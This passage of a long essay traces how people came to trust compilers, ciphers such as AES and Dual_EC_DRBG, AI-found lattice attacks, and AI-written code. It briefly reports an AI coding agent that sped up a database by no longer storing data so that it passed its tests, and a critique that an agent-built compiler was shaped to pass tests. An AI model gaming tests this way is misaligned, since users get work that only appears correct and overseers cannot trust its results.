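The same agency, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took a very different approach to the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a cipher. Candidates had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, far too long to find by exhaustive search. Each team had to supply a complete specification, an estimate of the cipher's strength, an analysis of its resistance to known attacks, and working code. The winner had to let everyone use the cipher royalty-free.

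NIST accepted fifteen candidates in 1998 and asked the public, including the rival teams, to attack them. At the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's candidate while its designers were presenting it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and took comments for another year. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It considered all five finalists secure enough, so it gave speed and simplicity a lot of weight.

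The designers expected people to ask where their tables came from. IBM's team, which again included Coppersmith, generated its table by putting digits of *e* and π through a published scrambling function. Daemen and Rijmen built theirs from a short algebraic formula and explained why they had chosen it. For any input difference, the most likely output difference has a probability of 1 in 64. They also proved that any chain of differences across four rounds must pass through at least 25 table lookups, which makes its probability at most about (1/64)²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰. They wrote in their proposal that anyone who still suspected a backdoor could replace the table, because the rest of the cipher was strong enough to tolerate the change.

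Users of AES thus had the design rationale from the beginning and were free to inspect everything. They still have no proof that the cipher is secure. The calculation rules out one family of attacks, and for the rest, users rely on the fact that cryptographers have tried and failed to break it. The best general attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack that works only on versions of AES with fewer rounds.

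### The generator with two unexplained constants

An attacker who can predict a cipher's keys does not have to break the cipher, so the random number generator that supplies the keys matters just as much. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and repeatedly adding a point to itself multiplies it by a whole number. This multiplication is easy to compute, but nobody knew a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard gave the coordinates of both points but did not explain how *Q* was chosen.

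Powers and remainders behave in a similar way and are easier to follow. In this example, *Q* is 5, *P* is 10, and each power is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs 5ˢ and then replaces *s* with 10ˢ. If *s* starts at 7, the generator outputs 17, replaces *s* with 14, and then outputs 13.

With numbers hundreds of digits long, someone who saw the 17 could not work back to the 7. But here 10 is the remainder of 5³. Whoever knows about that 3 can cube the output:

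17³ = (5⁷)³ = (5³)⁷ = 10⁷ = 14

That is the next secret number, and it determines every later output. The real generator omits 16 bits of each 256-bit value, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output to find the right one.

Statistical tests could not expose this, because the output is the same whether or not somebody knows the relation between *P* and *Q*. In 2006 researchers found a very slight unevenness in the output, but it arose because the generator discarded too few bits and had nothing to do with the hidden number. As with Thompson's sabotaged compiler, reading the program would not help either, since the code does exactly what the standard specifies.

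People involved in the standard had seen the problem early. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. A colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it more openly. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short talk at a cryptography conference that whoever had chosen the points could know the hidden number and predict the output. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

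They could not have proved such an accusation. Finding the hidden number from the published points means solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves useful in cryptography, so the warning showed only that a backdoor was possible. NIST left the generator in the standard. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones. Many cryptographers also assumed that nobody would choose a generator so much slower than the alternatives.

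RSA Security made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its widely sold BSAFE toolkit in 2004, before the standard specifying the generator was final. Programmers who used the toolkit got the generator without choosing it, and their products worked normally, so customers had nothing to complain about.

In September 2013, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and RSA Security gave its customers the same advice. In December, Reuters reported that RSA Security had received $10 million from the NSA under a contract that made the generator its default. The company denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products. NIST dropped the generator from its draft standard in April 2014 and from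 the final version in June 2015.

The documents gave users evidence about intent, which the mathematics could not. But the 2007 warning was already reason enough to act, because *Q* should have come from a procedure that everyone could repeat, whether or not the NSA held the hidden number. The danger was demonstrated in 2015, when the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, which an intruder had replaced in 2012. Whoever chose the new value could decrypt customers' private network traffic.

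### Lattice cryptography in 2026

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST ran another open competition and published its first replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company (*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026).

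In the underlying problem, an attacker must solve a long list of equations in the same unknowns, where each total is off by a small random error. Elimination, the method taught in school algebra, would find the unknowns if the totals were exact, but here it makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by using equations whose coefficients follow a pattern, so that one row of numbers determines a whole block. Cryptographers call the lattices that correspond to such equations structured lattices.

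Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern in structured lattices, on the assumption that these lattices are as hard to break as generic ones. Security proofs for structured lattices also rest on their own assumptions. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objects that one well-known proof assumes that problems on a special class called ideal lattices are hard, and argues that no expert would now choose these lattices as a foundation. The blog questions this assumption, which mathematicians have not proved, rather than the proof's reasoning.

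In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a better attack on HAWK, a different lattice design that was a candidate for a further signature standard. They had found it using an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, and the estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The two larger versions were weakened but remained impractical to attack. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers, who had seen the attack in June, withdrew the scheme 17 hours after it became public. Researchers had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review, so four years of failed attacks were evidently weaker evidence of its security than they had seemed.

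On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of lattice results from an internal research version of Claude, with proofs checked by the program Lean. Three support the security of lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time on certain structured lattices. Its running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth. Leaving out constants, when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, a running time of 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while a running time of *n* to the power log₂ *n* grows only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

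The constants determine whether the attack is practical at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers that saw the work two weeks before publication, estimated them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). By its estimate, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. Both standards also fix *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so users never increase *n*, the change that would most favor the new algorithm.

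Aaronson (2026) was blunter in *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote that the structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, so some of the main "post-quantum" systems are not really post-quantum, although he added that the algorithm appears impractical. His view is compatible with the panel's because he was judging the mathematical assumption, which had failed in the form theorists use, while the panel was judging two particular systems, which remain unbroken. Engineers deploying ML-KEM need the panel's judgement now, but they also have reason to care about Aaronson's, since the panel expects researchers to improve the attack and does not know whether it will ever extend to the standards.

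The panel advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because delay would leave them with older systems that take far fewer quantum operations to break. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organizations to adopt them faster.

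Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, took some comfort from the episode. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he argued that the AI companies were evidently examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they had found. That inference is fair, but its strength depends on how hard they tried. CIRG also asked the companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. Trust in a cipher depends on the public record, and an unreported failed attack adds nothing to that record.

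Scrutiny can also remove doubts about a system. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed in August that no repair to the argument could make the algorithm work.

Older cryptography was in more doubt by then. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor NIST named the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic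 on X*, observed that NIST's statement of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice work.

As with DES, outsiders tried to reconstruct the reasons from the official advice. The NSA's guidance of 2 December told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, but it accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Valsorda inferred that someone had seriously weakened the common 256-bit curves. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion and guessed that the AI systems had made no progress on factoring. Neither had confirmation, but Valsorda was already planning to replace the 256-bit curves wherever he had the authority.

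## Which failures led to demands for understanding

When compilers, arithmetic hardware, numerical libraries or ciphers failed, people usually asked for a repair or better tests. Only some failures led them to ask for the design rationale, a way to inspect or reproduce the component, or a proof.

The reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm belongs in the comparison because nothing went wrong with it. When most of the coefficients in a large set of equations are zero, a program can save memory by renumbering the unknowns so that the nonzero coefficients lie close together. The Cuthill–McKee algorithm chooses such a numbering, and programmers discovered that reversing that numbering worked far better. According to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), programmers knew this for years from laboratory tests, field trials and production use before anyone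 could show why.

| Component | Accepted on | What failed | Who found it | What people demanded | What they got | Who ended up understanding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN compiler | Speed, cost, plausible results | Translation errors | Users | Repairs | Correction cards, a full listing | Its authors, section by section |
| C compilers | Validation suites, everyday use | Crashes and miscompilations | Researchers using Csmith | Better tests | Better tests, and one largely proved compiler | Their developers, part by part |
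| Compiled code at Sizewell B | Reviews, tests, comparison with the source | Nothing known | Nobody | Proof that it matched the source | That proof | Analysts, who understood the program but not the compiler |
| Compilers that might hide a backdoor | Clean source code | Thompson's demonstration | Thompson | A way to reproduce the executable | Double-compiling, reproducible builds | Their developers, as before |
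| Pentium divider | Intel's tests | Missing table entries | Intel, then Nicely | Replacement; a few wanted inspection | Replacement, an error list, proofs of later chips | Intel, then Coe and other outsiders |
| Individual defective processors | Factory tests | Occasional wrong results | Google and Facebook engineers | Better tests | Repeated tests in service | The designers, throughout |
| Reverse Cuthill–McKee | Tests, production use | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | A proof anyway | Mathematicians |
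| Excel's statistics | Familiarity, normal-looking results | Variances, random numbers | Statisticians | Repairs | Partial repairs, years later | Statisticians, from the start |
| R250 generator | Statistical tests, years of use | Ising simulations | Ferrenberg's group | Better tests, then an explanation | Both, the explanation after 12 years | Mertens and Bauke |
| Seismic packages | Company tests, everyday use | Agreement between packages | Hatton and Roberts | Independent reproduction | Repairs of particular faults | Each firm's developers, in part |
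| Brain-scan packages | Published theory, everyday use | False alarm rates | Eklund and colleagues | Better tests, shared data | Corrections, but slow changes of habit | Specialists, some of whom already knew the theory's limits |
| DES | Government approval, failed attacks | The short key, not the tables | Diffie and Hellman | Design rationale | The design rules, after 17 years | IBM and the NSA, then everyone |
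| Dual_EC_DRBG | A government standard | Trust in an unexplained constant | Kelsey, then Shumow and Ferguson | The origin of *Q* | Withdrawal, but not the origin | Perhaps only whoever chose *Q* |
| HAWK signatures | Expert review | Resistance to a new attack | Anthropic's researchers, with an AI model | Nothing further | Withdrawal | Cryptographers, throughout |

### Six possible explanations

The size of the harm does not explain well which failures led to demands for understanding. Pentium owners could point to almost no damage, yet their complaints cost Intel $475 million. Hatton warned that faulty seismic software could put an expensive oil well in the wrong place, and he got little beyond bug fixes. At Sizewell B, nobody had been hurt when the inspectorate demanded its comparison. The inspectors were acting on harm they feared, as regulators are meant to, and they had few actual deaths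 to go on. Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who had long championed program proofs, conceded in 1996 that software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

Silent errors also don't explain why only some failures led to demands for understanding, because nearly every failure in the table was silent. C compilers, Excel and the Pentium all gave wrong results without warning, but their users asked for different things. Silence probably explains why people wanted better oracles, since programmers have less need for an oracle when a crash makes it obvious that something is wrong.

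Practitioners demanded the design rationale in cases where there were signs of concealment. IBM and the NSA withheld the rules behind the DES tables, and nobody would say where *Q* came from. This pattern is partly a matter of definition, since nobody has to demand reasons that the designers have already published, as the AES designers had. Ordinary commercial secrecy was not enough to provoke such a demand. Excel and several of the failing C compilers were closed products, but few of their users asked to look inside. Intel's case was different because Coe thought the company was playing down a known error.

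Passing a test is much weaker evidence when there may be an adversary, because whoever plants a backdoor can make sure that the component still passes. People asked for more than tests in the cases of DES, Dual_EC_DRBG and tampered compilers. Reasons were also withheld in the first two cases, so they cannot show whether the adversary or the concealment mattered. After Thompson's lecture on tampered compilers, Wheeler and others worked out how to check GCC's executable, even though its developers had published their source and hidden nothing. The Pentium case involved concealment but no adversary, and most owners just wanted a new chip. The adversary seems to matter more than concealment, though this comparison is thin. HAWK's designers had adversaries in mind from the start, but they had already published everything, so people could only ask for further attempts to break it.

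Whether people had a practical way to inspect a component or prove it correct is a better guide to how much understanding they got than to how much they wanted. Arithmetic has a short specification, so a proof was feasible, and some engineers pursued one before any public failure. *Shelves of Technical Books*, a reader's chronology of the history of program proof, dates the formal verification of the Inmos T800 processor's built-in floating-point instructions to 1987, seven years before the Pentium error became public. A proved C compiler took years of specialist work, while switching off the optimizer for one file took almost no effort. DES is the exception, because IBM could have published its rules at little expense, but secrecy prevented it.

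The remaining explanation is that demands for understanding succeeded when the people making them had power, and it fits the cases well. The inspectorate could refuse to let Sizewell B run. In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. According to the chronology, the top class, A1, required a proof of the design, and Honeywell produced the first A1 system two years later. Outsiders without such power waited 17 years for the DES design rules. The 2007 warning about Dual_EC_DRBG changed little for six years, and the government's certification rules required products to use the suspect constants.

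But powerful buyers do not always ask for understanding. The same Department of Defense settled for a test suite when it certified Ada compilers. After IBM stopped selling Pentium computers, Intel offered unconditional replacements rather than a better explanation of the fault.

The possible presence of an adversary and the power of whoever made the demand therefore help explain demands that went beyond tests. The availability of a practical method helps explain whether anyone met those demands. Concealment helps explain only demands for the design rationale. The harm already done and whether the errors gave any visible sign explain little.

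Fourteen cases cannot establish causes, however. Six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, and most of those combinations never occur in the table. The selection is also biased, since several of these cases are famous because someone complained. A bad routine that annoyed a few people and then fell out of use would not appear in the histories.

### Whether a proof persuades anyone

A powerful buyer who demands a proof and gets one still has to believe it. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that nobody would believe proofs of programs, and that the effort to produce them was therefore "bound to fail".

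They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it interesting, the proof circulates as a draft, and referees read it. Other people then restate it in their own terms, generalize it, and use it in their own work. This process gradually builds confidence in the proof and corrects errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another of their examples, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither side could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted towards the Americans when a third group produced a proof that agreed with theirs.

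De Millo and colleagues argued that a program verification can never go through this process because nobody will read it. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Real specifications are also long and peculiar (the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates) and change all the time. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof of one version would help with the next.

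The journal printed replies that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Several writers were delighted. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful, and he preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed sharply. He wrote that before Euclid, people could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. He argued that programmers who relied on test cases were in the same position, and that an unproved program was a conjecture.

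W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the paper point by point. One of the answers was a story about a short program that sorts 100 numbers. It compares each number with the next and moves forward if they are in order. If they are not, it swaps them and moves back one place. Because its position goes up and down, it is not obvious that the program ever stops. Maurer had left a colleague's office and driven about a mile down the motorway before seeing why it does. Let *U* be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and let *I* be the current position. Then

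2*U* − *I* + 99

gets smaller at every step. Moving forward raises *I* by 1, so the total falls by 1. A swap lowers both *U* and *I* by 1, so the total falls by 2 and rises by 1. At the very first position the program cannot move back, so it swaps and moves forward, and the total falls by 3. The total is a whole number that never drops below zero, so it cannot keep falling for ever. Maurer drove back to tell the colleague.

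This was meant to show that people do get excited about verifications. De Millo and colleagues replied that the example supported their own argument, because the sorting program was compact, clean and interesting. They doubted that Maurer would think as hard about a report-writing routine buried in an accounting package.

Maurer had a better argument, which was that people can come to trust something without reading it. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, but people trust the compiler, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

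In a 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues called it basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real task. CompCert, seL4 and the arithmetic in Intel's processors are all counterexamples, and engineers also learned to reuse most of a proof when the design changed. The paper's account of how people come to believe things holds up better. CompCert owes a good part of its reputation to outsiders' failed attempts to break its proved parts. Such testing is a social process in the paper's sense, even though hardly anyone read the proof line by line. De Millo and colleagues were also right to worry about specifications, which later let some bugs past Intel's proofs.

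Lamport later wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that the paper made excellent observations but presented the choice as one between sensible engineers and the most naive advocates of verification, though he admitted that there were quite a few such advocates. Clayton, in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, thought the paper still seemed true to a working programmer because it described the mismatch between laborious proofs and constantly changing code.

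### MacKenzie's history and the certainty trough

Clayton was reviewing *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of these arguments. In his own review for American Scientist (2002), Brian Hayes identifies the book's central question as whether a proof is an exercise in formal logic or a process by which people reach agreement. MacKenzie presents both sides. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they used a computer to check 1,936 map configurations, and some mathematicians objected that no person could follow the whole argument. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that applying mathematical proof to a program is a category mistake, because the program runs on a physical machine. His objection is a fair reminder that a chip can break, but Hayes was right that it seldom affects decisions in practice.

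MacKenzie also followed a legal dispute in which a customer questioned what a mathematical proof had established. In the 1980s British defence researchers designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical equipment, and its promoters advertised it as mathematically proved. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging among other things that nobody had really proved the design. Researchers had proved links between some of the descriptions of the chip, but not a complete chain down to the circuit. The case would have put the meaning of "proof" before a judge, but Charter went into liquidation before it came to court.

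In an earlier study of missile guidance, MacKenzie had asked who trusts a technology most. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the least uncertain people are those who use the technology or manage programmes that depend on it. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain because they know how they arrived at it, and people who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival are very uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the makers therefore dips in the middle, which is the trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect the makers to be the most confident and ignorant outsiders the most fearful.

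In several of the component histories, some groups had more doubts about a technology than others. NIST's John Kelsey was asking about *Q* in 2004, while programmers who used RSA Security's toolkit did not know there was a question about it. Many users of the brain-scan formulas were unaware of limits that specialists knew about. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated that the Pentium error would occur much more often than Intel had estimated. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people also generally overestimated the accuracy of language models, though that study did not measure how confident the models' makers were.

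DES does not fit, since its designers had better grounds for confidence in the tables than anyone else. The assumption that makers are the best judges is also doubtful. Myanna Lahsen (2005) studied the people who build and use climate models and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to say who counted as a maker, because many groups contribute to one model. The cases in the table support her first finding. Ferrenberg was a user of random number generators, and Eklund and colleagues found the false alarms by testing other people's software. The Pentium's designers were too confident about the lookup table entries they had left empty.

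### Deciding that a test resembles use

Trevor Pinch, another sociologist, argued in 1993 that a test result is evidence about later use only if people judge the two situations similar in the ways that matter. The test itself cannot show that they are similar, and anyone with a reason to question that judgement can do so.

In a 2007 study, John Downer examined bird-strike tests, in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. The engineers have to decide how many birds to fire, how heavy, how fast and at which part of the engine. Artificial birds of a standard weight and texture would make the results easier to repeat, but would make the test less like flying into a flock. Further tests don't settle which version is realistic, because somebody has to judge whether those tests are realistic too. In January 2009 an airliner hit Canada geese after leaving New York, lost almost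 all its thrust and landed in the Hudson River. Investigators found that the size and number of the birds exceeded what the certification tests required an engine to withstand.

Much of the argument over components can be seen as a dispute about whether test cases resembled real use. Intel and IBM agreed about which divisions the Pentium got wrong but disagreed about which divisions people do in practice. Compiler developers could ask whether Csmith's strange programs resembled real ones, and Flandin and Friston asked whether a pretend task resembled a real brain-scan experiment.

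People also have a practical reason to want to know how a component works. Without that knowledge, they have to guess which differences between the test and real use are important. IBM's researchers could object to Intel's assumption that digits were random because others had by then worked out which divisors were dangerous. Knowing the mechanism does not settle how often dangerous inputs occur, as IBM's exaggerated count of divisions showed, but it leaves much less to dispute.

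Downer later argued, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), that airliners became reliable through both testing and decades of service, in which manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from crashes. This experience let them gradually correct their judgements about which tests were realistic. Manufacturers can't do the same with a product that changes every few months or that can't be allowed to fail even once.

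### Correct proofs that mathematicians still want to understand

In all the component cases, people wanted understanding mainly to decide whether to trust an answer. Mathematicians have recently asked for it when the answer was not in doubt. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao, a signatory, posted on his blog. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

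The medalists accept that AI models can now solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem was only ever "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying that idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work, the field gets the answer without that understanding. The medalists warn that mass-producing "true/false" verdicts could destroy fertile ground.

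The medalists want to know why a theorem is true, and neither a machine-checked proof nor better tests would meet that demand. The closest demand from engineers was for a design rationale, but they wanted to know why somebody chose a constant. De Millo and colleagues had quoted the Bourbaki group of mathematicians making a similar point, that someone who has only checked each step of a proof has not understood it. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

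According to Scientific American, the mathematician Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology objected that companies keep their methods private. This complaint is separate from the medalists' and closer to the engineers' demand for inspection. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods. Publishing everything about a model would satisfy Portegies, but it could still leave the medalists with a proof that nobody can explain.

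None of the six explanations would have predicted the medalists' statement, because no component had given a wrong answer and the signatories have little power over the companies. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, made the second point bluntly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), writing that nobody should be surprised that corporations do not share mathematicians' aims. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities have rewarded people for decades for how many papers they publish. If mathematicians now think output is a poor measure, they could start by changing how they hire.

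Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in the other response that understanding is relative and in some sense a luxury. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can understand. Nguyen compared the change to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without the expertise that sailors once needed.

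The comparison with satellite navigation works for someone who only wants to use a theorem. But people can use satellite navigation without understanding it because engineers understand it very well. Similarly, each part of the classification of finite simple groups has had people who understood it and could answer questions about it. The medalists are worried about theorems that nobody will understand unless someone does the work to understand them.

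## How AI models and AI-written code differ from earlier components

Software companies now accept a lot of AI-written code that few people, if any, have read closely. Defenders of the practice sometimes compare it to using a compiler, since hardly anyone reads compiled machine code either. The comparison is about the code, an ordinary program that people can read, test and prove things about. The model that wrote it is a much less familiar kind of component.

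### The compiler analogy

A compiler only has to preserve the precise meaning of the program it is given. An AI coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, usually starts from a request in English that leaves most of the requirements unstated. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed its tests. A compiler that did this would be breaking the rules of the language, but people who ask for a faster database seldom state that it must still store their data.

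In *The Role of Code Proficiency in the Era of Generative AI*, Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona (2024) consider the gap between a prompt and the resulting code much wider than the gap between source code and machine code. They compare prompting to golf, because the engineer looks at where each attempt landed and tries again from there.

Compilers are also repeatable. The same compiler with the same settings should turn the same source into the same machine code every time, and Wheeler's check for tampered compilers depends on this. An AI model may answer the same prompt with a different program each time. This matters mainly when a team saves only the prompt and regenerates the program, because the earlier version's test results are then weak evidence about the new one. If the team saves the generated code instead, everyone builds from the same text.

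When the first FORTRAN compiler mistranslated a program, its developers could find the faulty rule and correct it. Nobody can do this when an AI model writes bad code. But engineers don't need to understand a tool if they check everything it produces. At Sizewell B, analysts treated the compiler as a black box and compared its output with the source code.

AI-written code is much easier to read than compiler output because agents usually write in programming languages designed for people, with meaningful names and comments. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona want engineers to take advantage of this, partly because software keeps changing. In 2024, Wine, a program that runs Windows software on other systems, had 4.8 million lines of code, and developers had added 2.5 million of them since 2018. People find it hard to change code they have not understood. This argument has weakened since 2024, because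 agents now make many of the changes too, but somebody still has to decide whether a change is right.

Before coding agents were common, engineers expected to treat AI-written code like a colleague's work. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed 11 software engineers about a model that translated programs from Java into Python. Most did not care how it worked, and one said, "If it's magic, I'm very happy with it." But one thought the architects in charge of a large conversion project would need to know. The engineers were relaxed because they planned to review and test the code as they would anyone else's. One said that at least one other person had reviewed every piece of code his team put into production.

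### Fewer people reading the code

That safeguard has weakened in at least one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output per developer doubled in the tenth month, and by April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

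| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Based on these figures and the table, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

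The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and after an AI-written change went in, its developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take both findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, which is also a weakness of proven-in-use arguments.

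Open-source projects also accept much AI-written code without recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed most of the others. People took part in a recorded review of about 16%. They probably reviewed more than that, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

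An AI reviewer does not fully replace a human one. If the reviewer and the author are similar models, they are likely to misunderstand the same things, just as separately generated programs often fail on the same inputs. If no person or very different program checks the code, its users depend mostly on the tests.

### A compiler that AI agents wrote

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over almost 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

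Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, reasoning that a model with an imperfect test will solve the wrong problem. Building Linux was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the second group, and the script could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. This let the agents work on different bugs.

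The agents' compiler had some obvious shortcomings. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for this code took more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that part instead. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimization switched off, and FORTRAN's first customers would not have accepted such slow code.

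The test suites missed more serious errors. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. In the original Csmith study, a 2010 version of GCC miscompiled about 54 programs in a million.

John Regehr, whose research group wrote both generators, then looked for the causes. One of the mistakes, Regehr (2026) reports, involved converting a number to a smaller type. If a program keeps only the last eight binary digits of 256, it is left with 0, which C treats as "false". When the compiler worked out in advance which branch a program would take, it ignored such conversions, so it would have kept the 256 and treated the condition as true. Regehr thought most of the bugs were the kind that come from not reading the language standard carefully, and could not remember finding any like them in GCC.

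Regehr cut each failing YARPGen program down to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. The Csmith result is more informative because Codex had seen only YARPGen failures, so it could not simply have adjusted the compiler to suit Csmith.

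Chris Lattner, one of LLVM's creators, had expected the compiler to do badly outside its tests. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he praises the compiler's textbook structure but argues that several design choices were made to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. The results from the first random programs supported that criticism. Regehr's repairs suggest that the problems were fairly shallow, at least for the parts of C that the two generators use, though he had no doubt that more bugs remained outside those parts.

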